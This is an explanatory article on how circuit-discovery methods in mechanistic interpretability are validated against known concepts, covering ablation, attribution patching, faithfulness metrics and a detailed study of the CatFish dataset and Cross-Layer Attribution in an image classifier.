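# Validating circuit discovery in neural networks against known concepts

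## What circuit discovery claims and how known concepts can test it

Circuit discovery is a group of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. The methods pick out a small part of the network, the circuit, as responsible for one behaviour or concept. For example, a language model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", and a circuit for that behaviour would be the few components that carry the plural from "keys" to the verb. Nobody knows the true answer in an ordinary network, because its weights come from training and no programmer documented what they do. Researchers therefore also test the methods on networks where they already know part of the answer. Some use image classifiers whose classes combine two familiar objects, others use tasks that chain two rules, and others use transformers whose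 algorithm a person wrote by hand.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier units by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, called an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The last layer produces the logits, one score for each class or each possible next word, and the highest score gives the answer.

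A network can be drawn as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge carries one node's output to another node. Researchers choose how large a node should be. In an image classifier, it is often a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture). In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it is usually an attention head, which moves information between words, or an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, so a node can read from any earlier node, not only from the layer just below. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards.

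A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. The early definition, in *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), was a subgraph of features and the weights between them, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. Later work on transformers tends to define a circuit by its behavior. Hanna and colleagues, for example, define it as the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on a task. This kind of definition doesn't specify what the nodes represent, so researchers have to propose an interpretation and then test it.

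Suppose a researcher marks some channels of an image classifier and says "this circuit computes tabby". CatFish, an image dataset built for such tests, has classes like tabby-pajama, which combine two objects. The researcher is making four claims: these channels, and not others, carry the information that a tabby cat is in the picture; the classifier uses that information when it answers; the channels can detect a tabby without the rest of the network; and they respond to tabbies in particular, rather than to fur or to something needed to classify every image. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, so one test is not enough.

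### Removing a component

The basic experiment is ablation, which means running the network as usual but replacing a component's activation to remove its information. If a channel has the value 7 on a photo of a tabby, zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many images, say 2. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, perhaps 0.5 on a photo of a fish.

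For language models, the other input is usually a "corrupted" version of the original, "clean" one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while replacing them with those from the same sentence in Italian locates the components that deal with the language. Resample ablation (also called activation patching) tests only for the difference between the two inputs, so a component that treats both alike will look unimportant even if the model needs it to complete the sentence.

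Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, but zero has no special meaning in the network and may push it into a state that no real input produces. Performance can then collapse even if the component did nothing relevant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the inputs and keep what is constant. In hand-compiled transformers, the choice between zero ablation and these methods changes which circuit is correct.

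Researchers can also ablate a whole node or only a single edge. If a stripe detector feeds both a tabby detector and a pajama detector, ablating the stripe detector removes its input to both, while ablating its edge to the tabby detector leaves its input to the pajama detector intact.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a search algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, removing one edge at a time and comparing the network's output with the original. ACDC leaves an edge out if removing it increases the difference by less than a set threshold. One of the paper's tasks was to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. The drawback is that every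 candidate edge needs its own run of the network.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Attribution replaces those runs with an estimate. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation measures how fast the output changes when the activation changes slightly. If an activation is 3 and its gradient is 0.5, setting the activation to zero should lower the output by about 1.5. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for every activation. The estimate is right only if the gradient stays at 0.5 as the activation goes from 3 to 0.

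Gradient times activation often fails to match the true effect of ablating a component. In the saturation problem, for example, it can give a score of 0 to a component on which the whole output depends. Suppose the output is f(a) = min(a, 1), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and is flat after that. At a = 3 the output is 1, and zeroing a brings it to 0, so the true effect of the ablation is 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so gradient times activation gives 0 × 3 = 0.

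Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated the problem with the same function written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplies that average by the distance. On the path from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by the distance, 3, gives 1, the true effect. This method always gives the true effect for a single variable, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. With many inputs, the attributions add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

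In practice, a program averages the slope over a few points. Five evenly spaced points here would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a slope of 1, so the estimate is 1/5 × 3 = 0.6, which is still inaccurate but much closer to the exact value than zero is.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the simple version, without the averaging, to all the edges of a transformer. They call this edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node u to node v the score is

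(z′ − z) · ∂L/∂v

where z is u's output on the clean input, z′ is its output on the corrupted input, and ∂L/∂v is the gradient of a loss L (a measure of how badly the model does the task) with respect to v's input, taken on the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The k edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign, then form the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues added the averaging and called the method EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, run the network on each blend, and use the average gradient in place of the single one. Five blends were enough in their experiments. EAP-IG differs slightly from the toy calculation, which moved the activation itself from 0 to 3. It changes the input instead, and an activation deep in the network takes whatever values the blended inputs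 produce. The exact recovery of the effect therefore does not carry over to each separate edge.

The estimates are not very good approximations to real ablation. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with measured effects on a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). Even so, on two of their three tasks, EAP agreed better than ACDC with circuits that people had found by hand. A method can get the sizes of the effects wrong and still rank the important edges near the top. This also seems to be how EAP-IG gains its advantage. Hanna and colleagues found that its total error was not consistently lower than EAP's, but that it did better on the few edges that matter most. On subject–verb agreement, the task with the keys and the cabinet, EAP's circuits failed completely until they held 1,000 edges, a failure that EAP-IG avoided.

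*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. The EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99%. This may be partly because EAP-IG ranks edges one by one, which can leave disconnected pieces through which no signal passes. A circuit can therefore perform poorly even if its edge scores are good.

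Some methods learn a mask instead of using search or a ranking. They freeze the network's weights and train a keep-or-drop setting for each component, rewarding masks that preserve the output and keep few components. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gather thirteen discovery algorithms of these kinds in one library, with EAP-IG as the recommended default.

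### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

Once a method has proposed a circuit, researchers use ablation again to test it. In a necessity test, they ablate the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. Without its tabby circuit, the classifier should no longer recognise tabbies. In a sufficiency test, they ablate everything *outside* the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. The tabby circuit alone should still be enough to recognise tabbies.

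"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. Heimersheim and Nanda call an activation sufficient if copying its clean value into a corrupted run restores the right answer. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron, which turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value restores "Prize" because that value already includes the effect of the head. But ablating everything except the neuron removes the input it needs, so the neuron is sufficient in their sense but not in the one above.

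A component can pass one test and fail the other, depending on how it combines with other components. If a node fires only when A *and* B are active, breaking either one breaks the behaviour. If A *or* B is enough, breaking only one changes nothing, so a necessity test that removes one component at a time will miss both. Real language models have similar redundancy in backup heads, which take over when another head fails. They tend to compensate only partly, restoring about 70% of the lost effect in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, so the original head can usually still be detected.

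Necessity tests also need a control, since removing any large piece of a network does damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating random components of the same number and kind. Most of the circuits made of heads and MLP layers did more damage than the random sets. The paper also tested each task after ablating the circuits of other tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's, so these circuits were necessary but barely specific to their tasks. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied across examples of the same task, and the neurons that recurred covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A researcher who finds a tabby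 circuit should therefore check that ablating it does little damage to accuracy on classes without tabbies.

Faithfulness is a numerical score for the sufficiency test. Hanna and colleagues define it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole model's performance on clean inputs, b′ is its performance on corrupted ones, and m is the circuit's performance with everything else ablated. Suppose performance is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If the model scores 4 on clean inputs and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. The complete network trivially has a faithfulness of 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size.

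A circuit's faithfulness score also means little unless we know what kind of ablation produced it. Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. In this task, if Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, the model should supply "Mary". The original paper reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Choices such as ablating edges instead of nodes, or resampling activations instead of averaging them, changed the score greatly, pushing it above 100% in some set-ups and below zero in others. Even with the method held fixed, the circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual sentences.

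### Comparing a circuit with a reference

If researchers already have a circuit they trust, called the reference circuit, they can compare its components directly with those of the discovered circuit instead of testing behaviour. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of components the two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For example, a reference circuit of {A, B, C, D} and a discovered circuit of {C, D, E} share two of five components, so the IoU is 0.4.

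By this measure, Li and Subramani's circuits depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of task. At the level of heads and MLP layers, circuits from two attribution methods run on the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while circuits from EAP-IG run on two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56.

Moderate overlap between circuits is also a poor predictor of how they behave. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) with the circuit for naming the country of a capital, and found a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. IoU counts every component equally, although a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP layer, matter far more than the rest.

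Computing IoU requires a finished circuit, so someone has to choose where to cut off the ranking. The ROC curve avoids that choice. Conmy and colleagues treat discovery as classifying each edge as inside or outside the reference circuit. At any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of reference edges that the method includes, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. Loosening the threshold raises both, and the curve plots one against the other. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen outside edge. For example, if a method ranks five edges and the reference edges come first and third, five of the six pairs of a reference edge and an outside edge are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

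Both measures are only as reliable as the reference. In trained language models, the reference is usually a circuit that researchers found earlier using their own ablations, and Syed and colleagues warn that such circuits are imperfect. A discovery method that correctly finds an edge those researchers missed gets a lower score.

### Three grades of knowledge

This is why researchers build test cases in which they know something for certain. What they know varies a good deal between cases.

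Researchers know which concepts are in a dataset like CatFish. The creators of its class tabby-pajama, for example, know that the images contain a tabby and pajamas. Researchers also know the rules that make up a task like "given a book, name the year its author was born": find the author, then find the author's birth year. They know the algorithm itself in a compiled transformer, whose weights a program such as Tracr generates from human-written code.

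Knowing the concepts or rules behind a task doesn't tell us what algorithm a network uses to perform it. A classifier of tabby-pajama, for example, may not contain a tabby part and a pajama part. Networks often use methods that people didn't expect, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects several cases. Image models have recognised elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards.

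Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models tasks of the form g(f(x)), which apply one rule, f, and then a second, g. They systematically tested whether the intermediate result f(x) appears inside the network as it computes the answer. They mainly used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they were the final ones and lists the words those activations would make most likely. They applied it to cases where Llama 3 (3B) could carry out each step separately and also got the combined answer right.

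The intermediate result was sometimes visible inside the model. When asked for the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the model represented the English "authentic" in its middle layers before "auténtico". When asked for the birth year of a film's director, it answered correctly with no trace of the director. Two arithmetic tasks with identical structure, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", differed in whether the intermediate values appeared. In most individual examples, the intermediate result was either clearly present or clearly absent, and its presence was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). Geometry was a better predictor (r² = 0.65), as the model tended to compute the answer directly when a single fixed shift led from the vectors representing the questions to those representing the answers.

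The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form, so failing to detect a step does not prove that the network skips it. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a second decoding method and with an intervention on the activations, and the results agreed. This is strong evidence that the rules of a task do not determine the steps a network takes to solve it.

This makes failures of circuit discovery hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher ablates the supposed tabby circuit and the classifier still labels tabby-pajama images correctly. The method may have chosen the wrong channels, or there may have been no tabby part to find because the classifier responds to striped fur against printed cotton as a single pattern. Knowing what is in the pictures doesn't show which explanation is right. A success is easier to interpret. If ablating one set of channels removes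 tabbies from every class that contains them and leaves the pajamas alone, then the network has separable parts that match the concepts, whatever else it computes.

When the algorithm is known and the choice of ablation is fixed, a missing edge is an error in the method. But compiled transformers are unrealistic test cases because they are tiny and were never trained. Sharkey and colleagues caution that research on toy models can favour methods that fail to generalise to the settings where safety is at stake.

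## CatFish: finding and removing concepts in an image classifier

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built CatFish to test a method for finding circuits in image classifiers. They trained a classifier on pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pajamas, and searched for the neurons that detect each object. Then they cut the connections between the tabby neurons and checked whether the classifier stopped recognizing the tabby but still recognized the pajamas.

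### Cross-Layer Attribution

The method, Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), starts from a set of images that share a concept and picks out neurons (here, whole channels) in several consecutive layers. Edge attribution patching scores an edge by its effect on the network's final output, whereas CLA scores a neuron by its effect on neurons in the next layer. This lets researchers look for concepts that have no output of their own. For example, a classifier trained on CatFish has outputs for tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick, but none for tabby.

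For a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next, the score on a single image is

|aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ

where aₘ is m's activation and ‖aₙ‖ is the overall size of n's response across the picture (the square root of the summed squares of its activations at every position). The score is large if m is active on the image and n is sensitive to m. CLA averages it over all the images and stores the results in an attribution matrix, with a row for each neuron m and a column for each neuron n.

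Suppose the next layer contains a tabby detector, and two neurons feed it. On pictures of tabbies, neuron P has an activation of 10, but the detector's gradient with respect to P is only 0.01, so P scores 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Neuron Q has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, so it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. If there is room for only one of them, CLA keeps Q, whereas a ranking by activation alone would choose P. P might respond to sharp contrast, which is present in the pictures but hardly affects the detector.

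Like any single gradient, the score can miss Q if the detector is already saturated. The gradient also keeps its sign, so a neuron that suppresses the detector gets a negative score and is left out of the circuit. Suppression matters in image classifiers. For example, *Zoom In* describes detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that inhibit each other, and CLA would tend to miss this inhibition.

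To turn the scores into a circuit, researchers first choose k, the number of neurons to select in each layer. CLA starts in the lowest layer with the k neurons that have the largest total attribution to the whole next layer. In the next layer, it picks the k neurons that receive the most attribution from those already chosen, and it continues upwards in the same way. It then sweeps back down, choosing each layer's neurons again by their attribution to the chosen neurons above. It keeps sweeping up and down until the set stops changing.

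A small example shows why the sweeps matter. Let k be 1, with neurons A and B in the lower layer and X, Y and Z in the upper one:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

CLA starts with A, which has the larger total because it has a moderate effect on everything, and then adds Y, the neuron that A affects most. On the way down, CLA replaces A with B, the neuron with the most attribution to Y. Another sweep changes nothing, so the circuit is B and Y.

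The sweeps don't always find the best set. With two layers, a new choice never lowers the total attribution inside the circuit, so the process must eventually stop, but it may stop before reaching the highest possible total. With three layers, each choice for the middle layer is based on only one neighbouring layer at a time.

The finished circuit includes every connection between chosen neurons in adjacent layers. CLA scores pairs of neurons but doesn't select individual edges. This is typical in vision, where circuit discovery has historically focused on neurons, channels or features, according to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026).

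In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) later compared CLA with their own method, which sets one neuron to zero at a time and measures how much the neurons in the next layer change. They removed and restored edges in the last block of ResNet-50, another image classifier, in order of the scores each method gave them. Performance changed slightly faster with CLA's ranking than with theirs, even though CLA estimates effects from gradients instead of measuring them.

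### Recovering a circuit that people found by hand

Before turning to CatFish, Rajaram and colleagues tried CLA on InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photos in 1,000 classes. As *Summit* (2019) explains, researchers usually treat InceptionV1 as nine main layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b. The *Zoom In* team had found a circuit for cars in two of the middle layers. They used feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly excites a neuron, to identify a car detector in mixed4c. They then found that the three neurons in mixed4b with the largest weights into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights also reflect the layout of a car, since windows excite the detector at the top of its receptive field and wheels excite it at the bottom.

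Rajaram and colleagues ran CLA with k = 5 on 100 photos of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, using the layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The resulting 15 neurons included all four from the circuit found by hand. This is very unlikely to be luck, because each layer has about 500 channels, and five random channels from mixed4b would include the three known ones less than once in a million tries.

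CLA also picked six other neurons in the two layers of the original circuit, so its IoU with that circuit is only 4/10. This is weak evidence against CLA. The hand search stopped at three inputs to one detector, so its circuit was probably incomplete, and Rajaram and colleagues report that the additional neurons are selective for cars too. They show the images that excite each neuron most.

But such images can hide a neuron's other roles. According to *Zoom In*, the layer after mixed4c in InceptionV1 has no pure car detector and spreads its representation of cars over neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, an arrangement called superposition. A CLA run on car photos alone can't distinguish a car neuron from a dog neuron that also carries information about cars.

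Rajaram and colleagues also ablated the car circuit by replacing the activations along all its paths with those from a photo of a banana. On images of sports cars, this changed the output more than doing the same to random neurons, neurons with large weights, or neurons with high attribution to the car outputs. The circuit therefore matters for recognising sports cars, but without a comparison on images of other things, the test doesn't show that it is specific to cars.

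### Images made of two known objects

CatFish provides that comparison. Rajaram and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes by hand so that their meanings would be clearly different, and made 20 of the 45 possible pairs into classes. The poster for *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* lists them all:

| Concept | Appears together with |
|---|---|
| tabby | hotpot, joystick, pajama, petridish |
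| tench (a fish) | hotpot, pajama, shoppingcart |
| sportscar | guillotine, hotpot, joystick, loafer |
| hotpot | loafer, sportscar, tabby, tench |
| shoppingcart | guillotine, joystick, loafer, pajama, tench |
| petridish | loafer, tabby |
| pajama | joystick, loafer, shoppingcart, tabby, tench |
| loafer | hotpot, pajama, petridish, shoppingcart, sportscar |
| joystick | guillotine, pajama, shoppingcart, sportscar, tabby |
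| guillotine | joystick, shoppingcart, sportscar |

A program makes each image by shrinking one photo of each object to 100 by 100 pixels and placing the two patches, without overlap, on a 300 by 300 pixel background in ImageNet's average colour. The training set has 3,000 images per class, or 60,000 in total. The validation and test images come from separate source photos, so the classifier can't do well on them by memorising individual photos.

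Rajaram and colleagues continued training, or fine-tuned, an InceptionV1 model already trained on ImageNet until it could recognize the 20 new classes. They call the result Inception-CatFish.

To find the tabby circuit, they ran CLA on 25 images that each contain two tabbies. There is no tabby-tabby class, so the network was not trained to classify such images in its CatFish training. These images are useful because they contain no other object that the circuit could pick up. They also make the later tests more demanding, since a circuit found on tabby-tabby images has to predict what happens on tabby-pajama images. The search covered the network's final three layers, usually called mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b.

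### Cutting the circuit's connections

Rajaram and colleagues tested these circuits with an intervention that they call edge pruning. It has four steps:

1. Run the network normally on an image and save the activations in the circuit's first two layers.
2. Set the circuit's neurons in the first of these layers to zero, and compute the next layer from the result.
3. In that next layer, restore the saved activation of every neuron outside the circuit.
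4. Let the network continue to its answer.

The intervention directly changes very little. The tabby neurons in mixed5a lose their input from the tabby neurons in mixed4e but still receive input from the other neurons in that layer. Neurons outside the circuit keep all their inputs. If k is 100 and each layer has 800 neurons, edge pruning cuts 100 × 100 = 10,000 of the 640,000 connections between the two layers, or about 1.6%. If the network can no longer recognise tabbies, those connections must have been important, and the rest of the network could not make up for their loss.

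Edge pruning does not act directly on the neurons that CLA chose in mixed5b. The CatFish results are therefore evidence about CLA's choices in mixed4e and mixed5a, but only indirect evidence about its choices in mixed5b.

Rajaram and colleagues also define a more aggressive intervention, circuit pruning, which sets the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer and gives all other neurons their saved activations. In a network like InceptionV1, where each main layer takes input only from the one below it, this has the same effect as zeroing the circuit's neurons in the circuit's last layer alone, because the procedure overwrites every neuron in that layer with either zero or its saved value. The researchers used circuit pruning to remove a text detector from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and edge pruning for CatFish.

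### Classes with and without the concept

For each concept, Rajaram and colleagues divided the 20 classes into positive classes, which contain it, and negative classes, which don't. Tabby has four positive classes and 16 negative ones. If CLA has found the tabby circuit, pruning it should lower accuracy on the positive classes without changing accuracy on the negative ones.

*Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If this neuron kept its roles after fine-tuning and was part of the tabby circuit, pruning that circuit could also damage the sportscar classes.

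Rajaram and colleagues pruned circuits of many sizes. For comparison, they also pruned equally large sets of neurons chosen at random, by weight size, or by activation on the same images. On positive classes, pruning the random neurons or those with large weights had almost no effect. Pruning the most active neurons clearly lowered accuracy, and pruning CLA's circuits lowered it much more.

When Rajaram and colleagues pruned CLA's circuits or the most active neurons, accuracy on negative classes rose slightly. They attribute this to the removal of wrong answers. For example, if the network sometimes mistakes a pajama-loafer image for tabby-pajama, making tabby classes less likely will correct some of those mistakes.

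The failure of the random neurons shows that the damage does not come simply from cutting that many connections. The comparison with large weights is less informative, because the paper describes this method only as choosing the neurons with the largest weights, which would have nothing to do with tabbies in particular. In the hand-found car circuit, a person first identified a car detector and then followed the largest weights into it.

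The most active neurons are the most meaningful comparison for CLA, because they were chosen using the same 25 images. They overlapped little with the neurons CLA chose. This fits the example of P and Q, because many neurons respond strongly to tabbies but have little influence on later layers. Taking the gradient into account therefore produced a circuit with more effect on the answer.

The classes also let us calculate how far accuracy should fall. A network that has completely lost tabby but still recognises the other object would have to guess among the classes that contain that object. If it guesses evenly, it will be right on 20% of tabby-pajama images, because five classes contain pajamas. It will also be right on 20% of tabby-joystick images, 25% of tabby-hotpot images, and 50% of tabby-petridish images, because only two classes contain a petri dish. The average is about 29%, compared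 with 5% for a network that guesses among all 20 classes. Perfect removal of a concept should therefore leave accuracy well above chance, and a fall well below 29% for tabby would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else.

CLA selects from hundreds of neurons in each layer, which should help it separate one concept from another. Li and Subramani built their language-model circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, and these circuits were unspecific mostly because they shared the same MLP layers across tasks.

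### Where the probability goes

A fall in accuracy does not show what the network has lost, so Rajaram and colleagues compared its outputs for all 20 classes before and after pruning each concept's circuit. For each concept, they used images from a class that contains it.

When they pruned the sportscar circuit, the network's probability on sportscar-loafer images spread roughly equally over all the classes that contain a loafer, such as sportscar-loafer, pajama-loafer and shoppingcart-loafer. They report the same pattern for the other concepts, with the probability split among the classes that contain the unpruned object.

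This pattern is much stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy, because most ways of damaging a network would not produce it. General damage would spread the probability over all 20 classes or push every image towards some default answer. If the circuit carried information about the combination of a sports car and a loafer, pruning it would presumably leave the other sports car classes as plausible as the other loafer classes. The observed pattern requires the network to lose information about the car while keeping information about the shoe in the same image. The loafer therefore serves as a control, processed in the same run with the same neurons set to zero.

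It also gives some evidence of how the network combines the two concepts. Suppose each detected object adds 5 to the logit of every class that contains it. On a sportscar-loafer image, the correct class has a logit of 10, the four other loafer classes and the three other sportscar classes have 5 each, and the remaining 12 have 0. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities proportional to e raised to each logit, assigns the correct class about 95%. If the sportscar evidence is removed, all five loafer classes have a logit of 5 and the other 15 have 0, so each loafer class gets just under 20%.

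Suppose instead that a class gets a logit of 10 only if the network detects *both* of its objects, and 0 otherwise. Without the sports car, no class meets its condition, so each of the 20 gets 5% and the loafer classes have no advantage. The pruning results are therefore more consistent with a network that adds up separate evidence for each object than with one that requires both at once.

InceptionV1's architecture makes it easy to classify images by adding up evidence. The network averages each channel of mixed5b over the image, and its final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of those averages. It can therefore recognise tabby-pajama by giving positive weights to tabby neurons and pajama neurons, without any neuron for the pair.

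A roughly equal split on average could mean that the network gives the two classes similar probabilities on every image, or that it strongly favors pajama-loafer on some images and shoppingcart-loafer on others. It has lost the sports car in both cases, but the first would be closer to the additive model. The published outputs are for CLA's circuits, so they don't show whether pruning the most active neurons would have spread the probability in the same way.

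### The overlap between concept circuits and class circuits

Rajaram and colleagues then asked whether the circuit for a class combines the circuits for its two concepts. They ran CLA on 25 tabby-pajama images with 2k neurons per layer, and compared the result with the union of the tabby and pajama circuits, each with k neurons per layer. The IoU between the combined-class circuit and the union was high across all classes. The tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick circuits shared five neurons across the three layers, and the images that activated these neurons most showed tabbies.

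An IoU has to be compared with what chance would produce. If two random sets each contain m of a layer's n neurons, they share about m²/n neurons on average. Their union then has about 2m − m²/n, and dividing the first number by the second gives an expected IoU of roughly

m/(2n − m)

For m = 100 and n = 800, the two sets share about 12.5 of the 187.5 neurons in their union, so the IoU is about 0.07. This chance level rises with circuit size, reaching 0.33 at m = 400, half of the layer.

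The highest possible IoU can also be below 1. If the tabby and pajama circuits have 50 neurons each and share 10, their union has 90 neurons, so its IoU with a class circuit of 100 neurons can't exceed 0.9.

Random sets are a weak standard here, because CLA might choose some of the same neurons for any CatFish image. All the images have the same plain background and square patches, so a neuron that responds to the border of a patch could appear in every circuit. Such overlap can be large, as it was between Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks. It would be better to compare the tabby-pajama circuit with the union of two wrong concepts, such as loafer and hotpot. If that overlap were nearly as high, the match with tabby and pajama would mean little.

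The pruning results are some evidence that the concept circuits don't consist mainly of neurons the network needs for every image, because pruning such neurons would have lowered accuracy on the negative classes.

More fundamentally, the two circuits are not independent measurements. The tabby-tabby and tabby-pajama images contain the same kind of patch, and CLA applies the same score to both. A channel responds to a local pattern wherever it appears, so a tabby patch will excite many of the same neurons whatever is next to it. Some overlap would therefore appear even if the network did not use those neurons to classify the image. Here, too, pruning provides evidence that overlap can't, because cutting the connections between the neurons changes the classification.

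Overlap also doesn't show how the network combines concepts. A class circuit could contain all the tabby neurons and all the pajama neurons whether the network adds their evidence, requires both, or uses one to suppress the other. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that concept circuits "directly compose" into class circuits, but the overlap shows only that the class circuit contains many of the same neurons. The evidence about how these neurons work together comes from how the probability spreads after pruning.

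### Objections that pruning does and does not answer

All ten concepts were ImageNet classes, which InceptionV1 had already learned to recognize before it was fine-tuned on CatFish. Fine-tuning could build on existing detectors, so it was likely to produce separate parts for tabby and pajama. This is an advantage for testing CLA, since a method can only find parts that are there. But pruning Inception-CatFish can't show whether a network trained only on pairs would develop a part for each object. Training the same architecture on CatFish from random weights would help to answer this.

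Another objection is to using zero as the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that ablation does harm in two ways: it deletes information about the input, and it can "spoof" later layers by giving them a value that is misleading or conflicts with their other inputs. To reduce the second effect, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. On a task where GPT-2 small must predict a name such as "Mary", the best constant for the median attention head or MLP layer caused only 11.1% of the loss that zero did, so most of the damage from zeroing such a component did not come from deleting the information it carried.

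Setting neurons to zero is probably less disruptive in InceptionV1. Its neurons end in a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so zero is an ordinary activation. A tabby neuron is expected to be roughly zero on a picture without a tabby. The stable accuracy on negative classes therefore can't show that zeroing is harmless, because the tabby neurons may already have been close to zero on those images.

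The spread of probability is a better answer to the objection. On sportscar-loafer images, the sportscar neurons should be active, so setting them to zero changes their activations, and the network still recognises the loafer. If zeroing had disrupted the later layers, the probability would probably not have settled on exactly the right five classes. Replacing the activations with averages or with those from another CatFish image would still be a useful check. The car circuit ablation was a similar check that used activations from a banana photo, but it was done on a different version of the network and measured only the overall change in output.

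Choosing the number of neurons is a separate problem. Researchers set k by hand and use the same value in every layer. If a network used 20 neurons for tabbies in one layer and 80 in the next, a circuit with k = 50 would include 30 irrelevant neurons in the first layer and leave out 30 relevant ones in the second. Rajaram and colleagues identify this fixed number of neurons per layer as CLA's main limitation.

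They found that the choice of k makes little difference to which neurons CLA prefers. They computed each circuit from scratch and compared it with the next larger one, and the IoU never fell below 0.85. Even if a 55-neuron circuit contained every neuron in the 50-neuron one, the IoU would be only 50/55, or 0.91, so larger circuits mostly add neurons to smaller ones, and the ranking seems dependable. But pruning doesn't reveal the right size. The probability of the correct class fell gradually as they pruned larger and larger tabby circuits, so the boundary of the circuit remains a matter of choice.

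Rajaram and colleagues also did not run a sufficiency test on the concept circuits. The results support the claim that the network uses these neurons, and uses them for tabbies in particular, but not the claim that these neurons are sufficient on their own.

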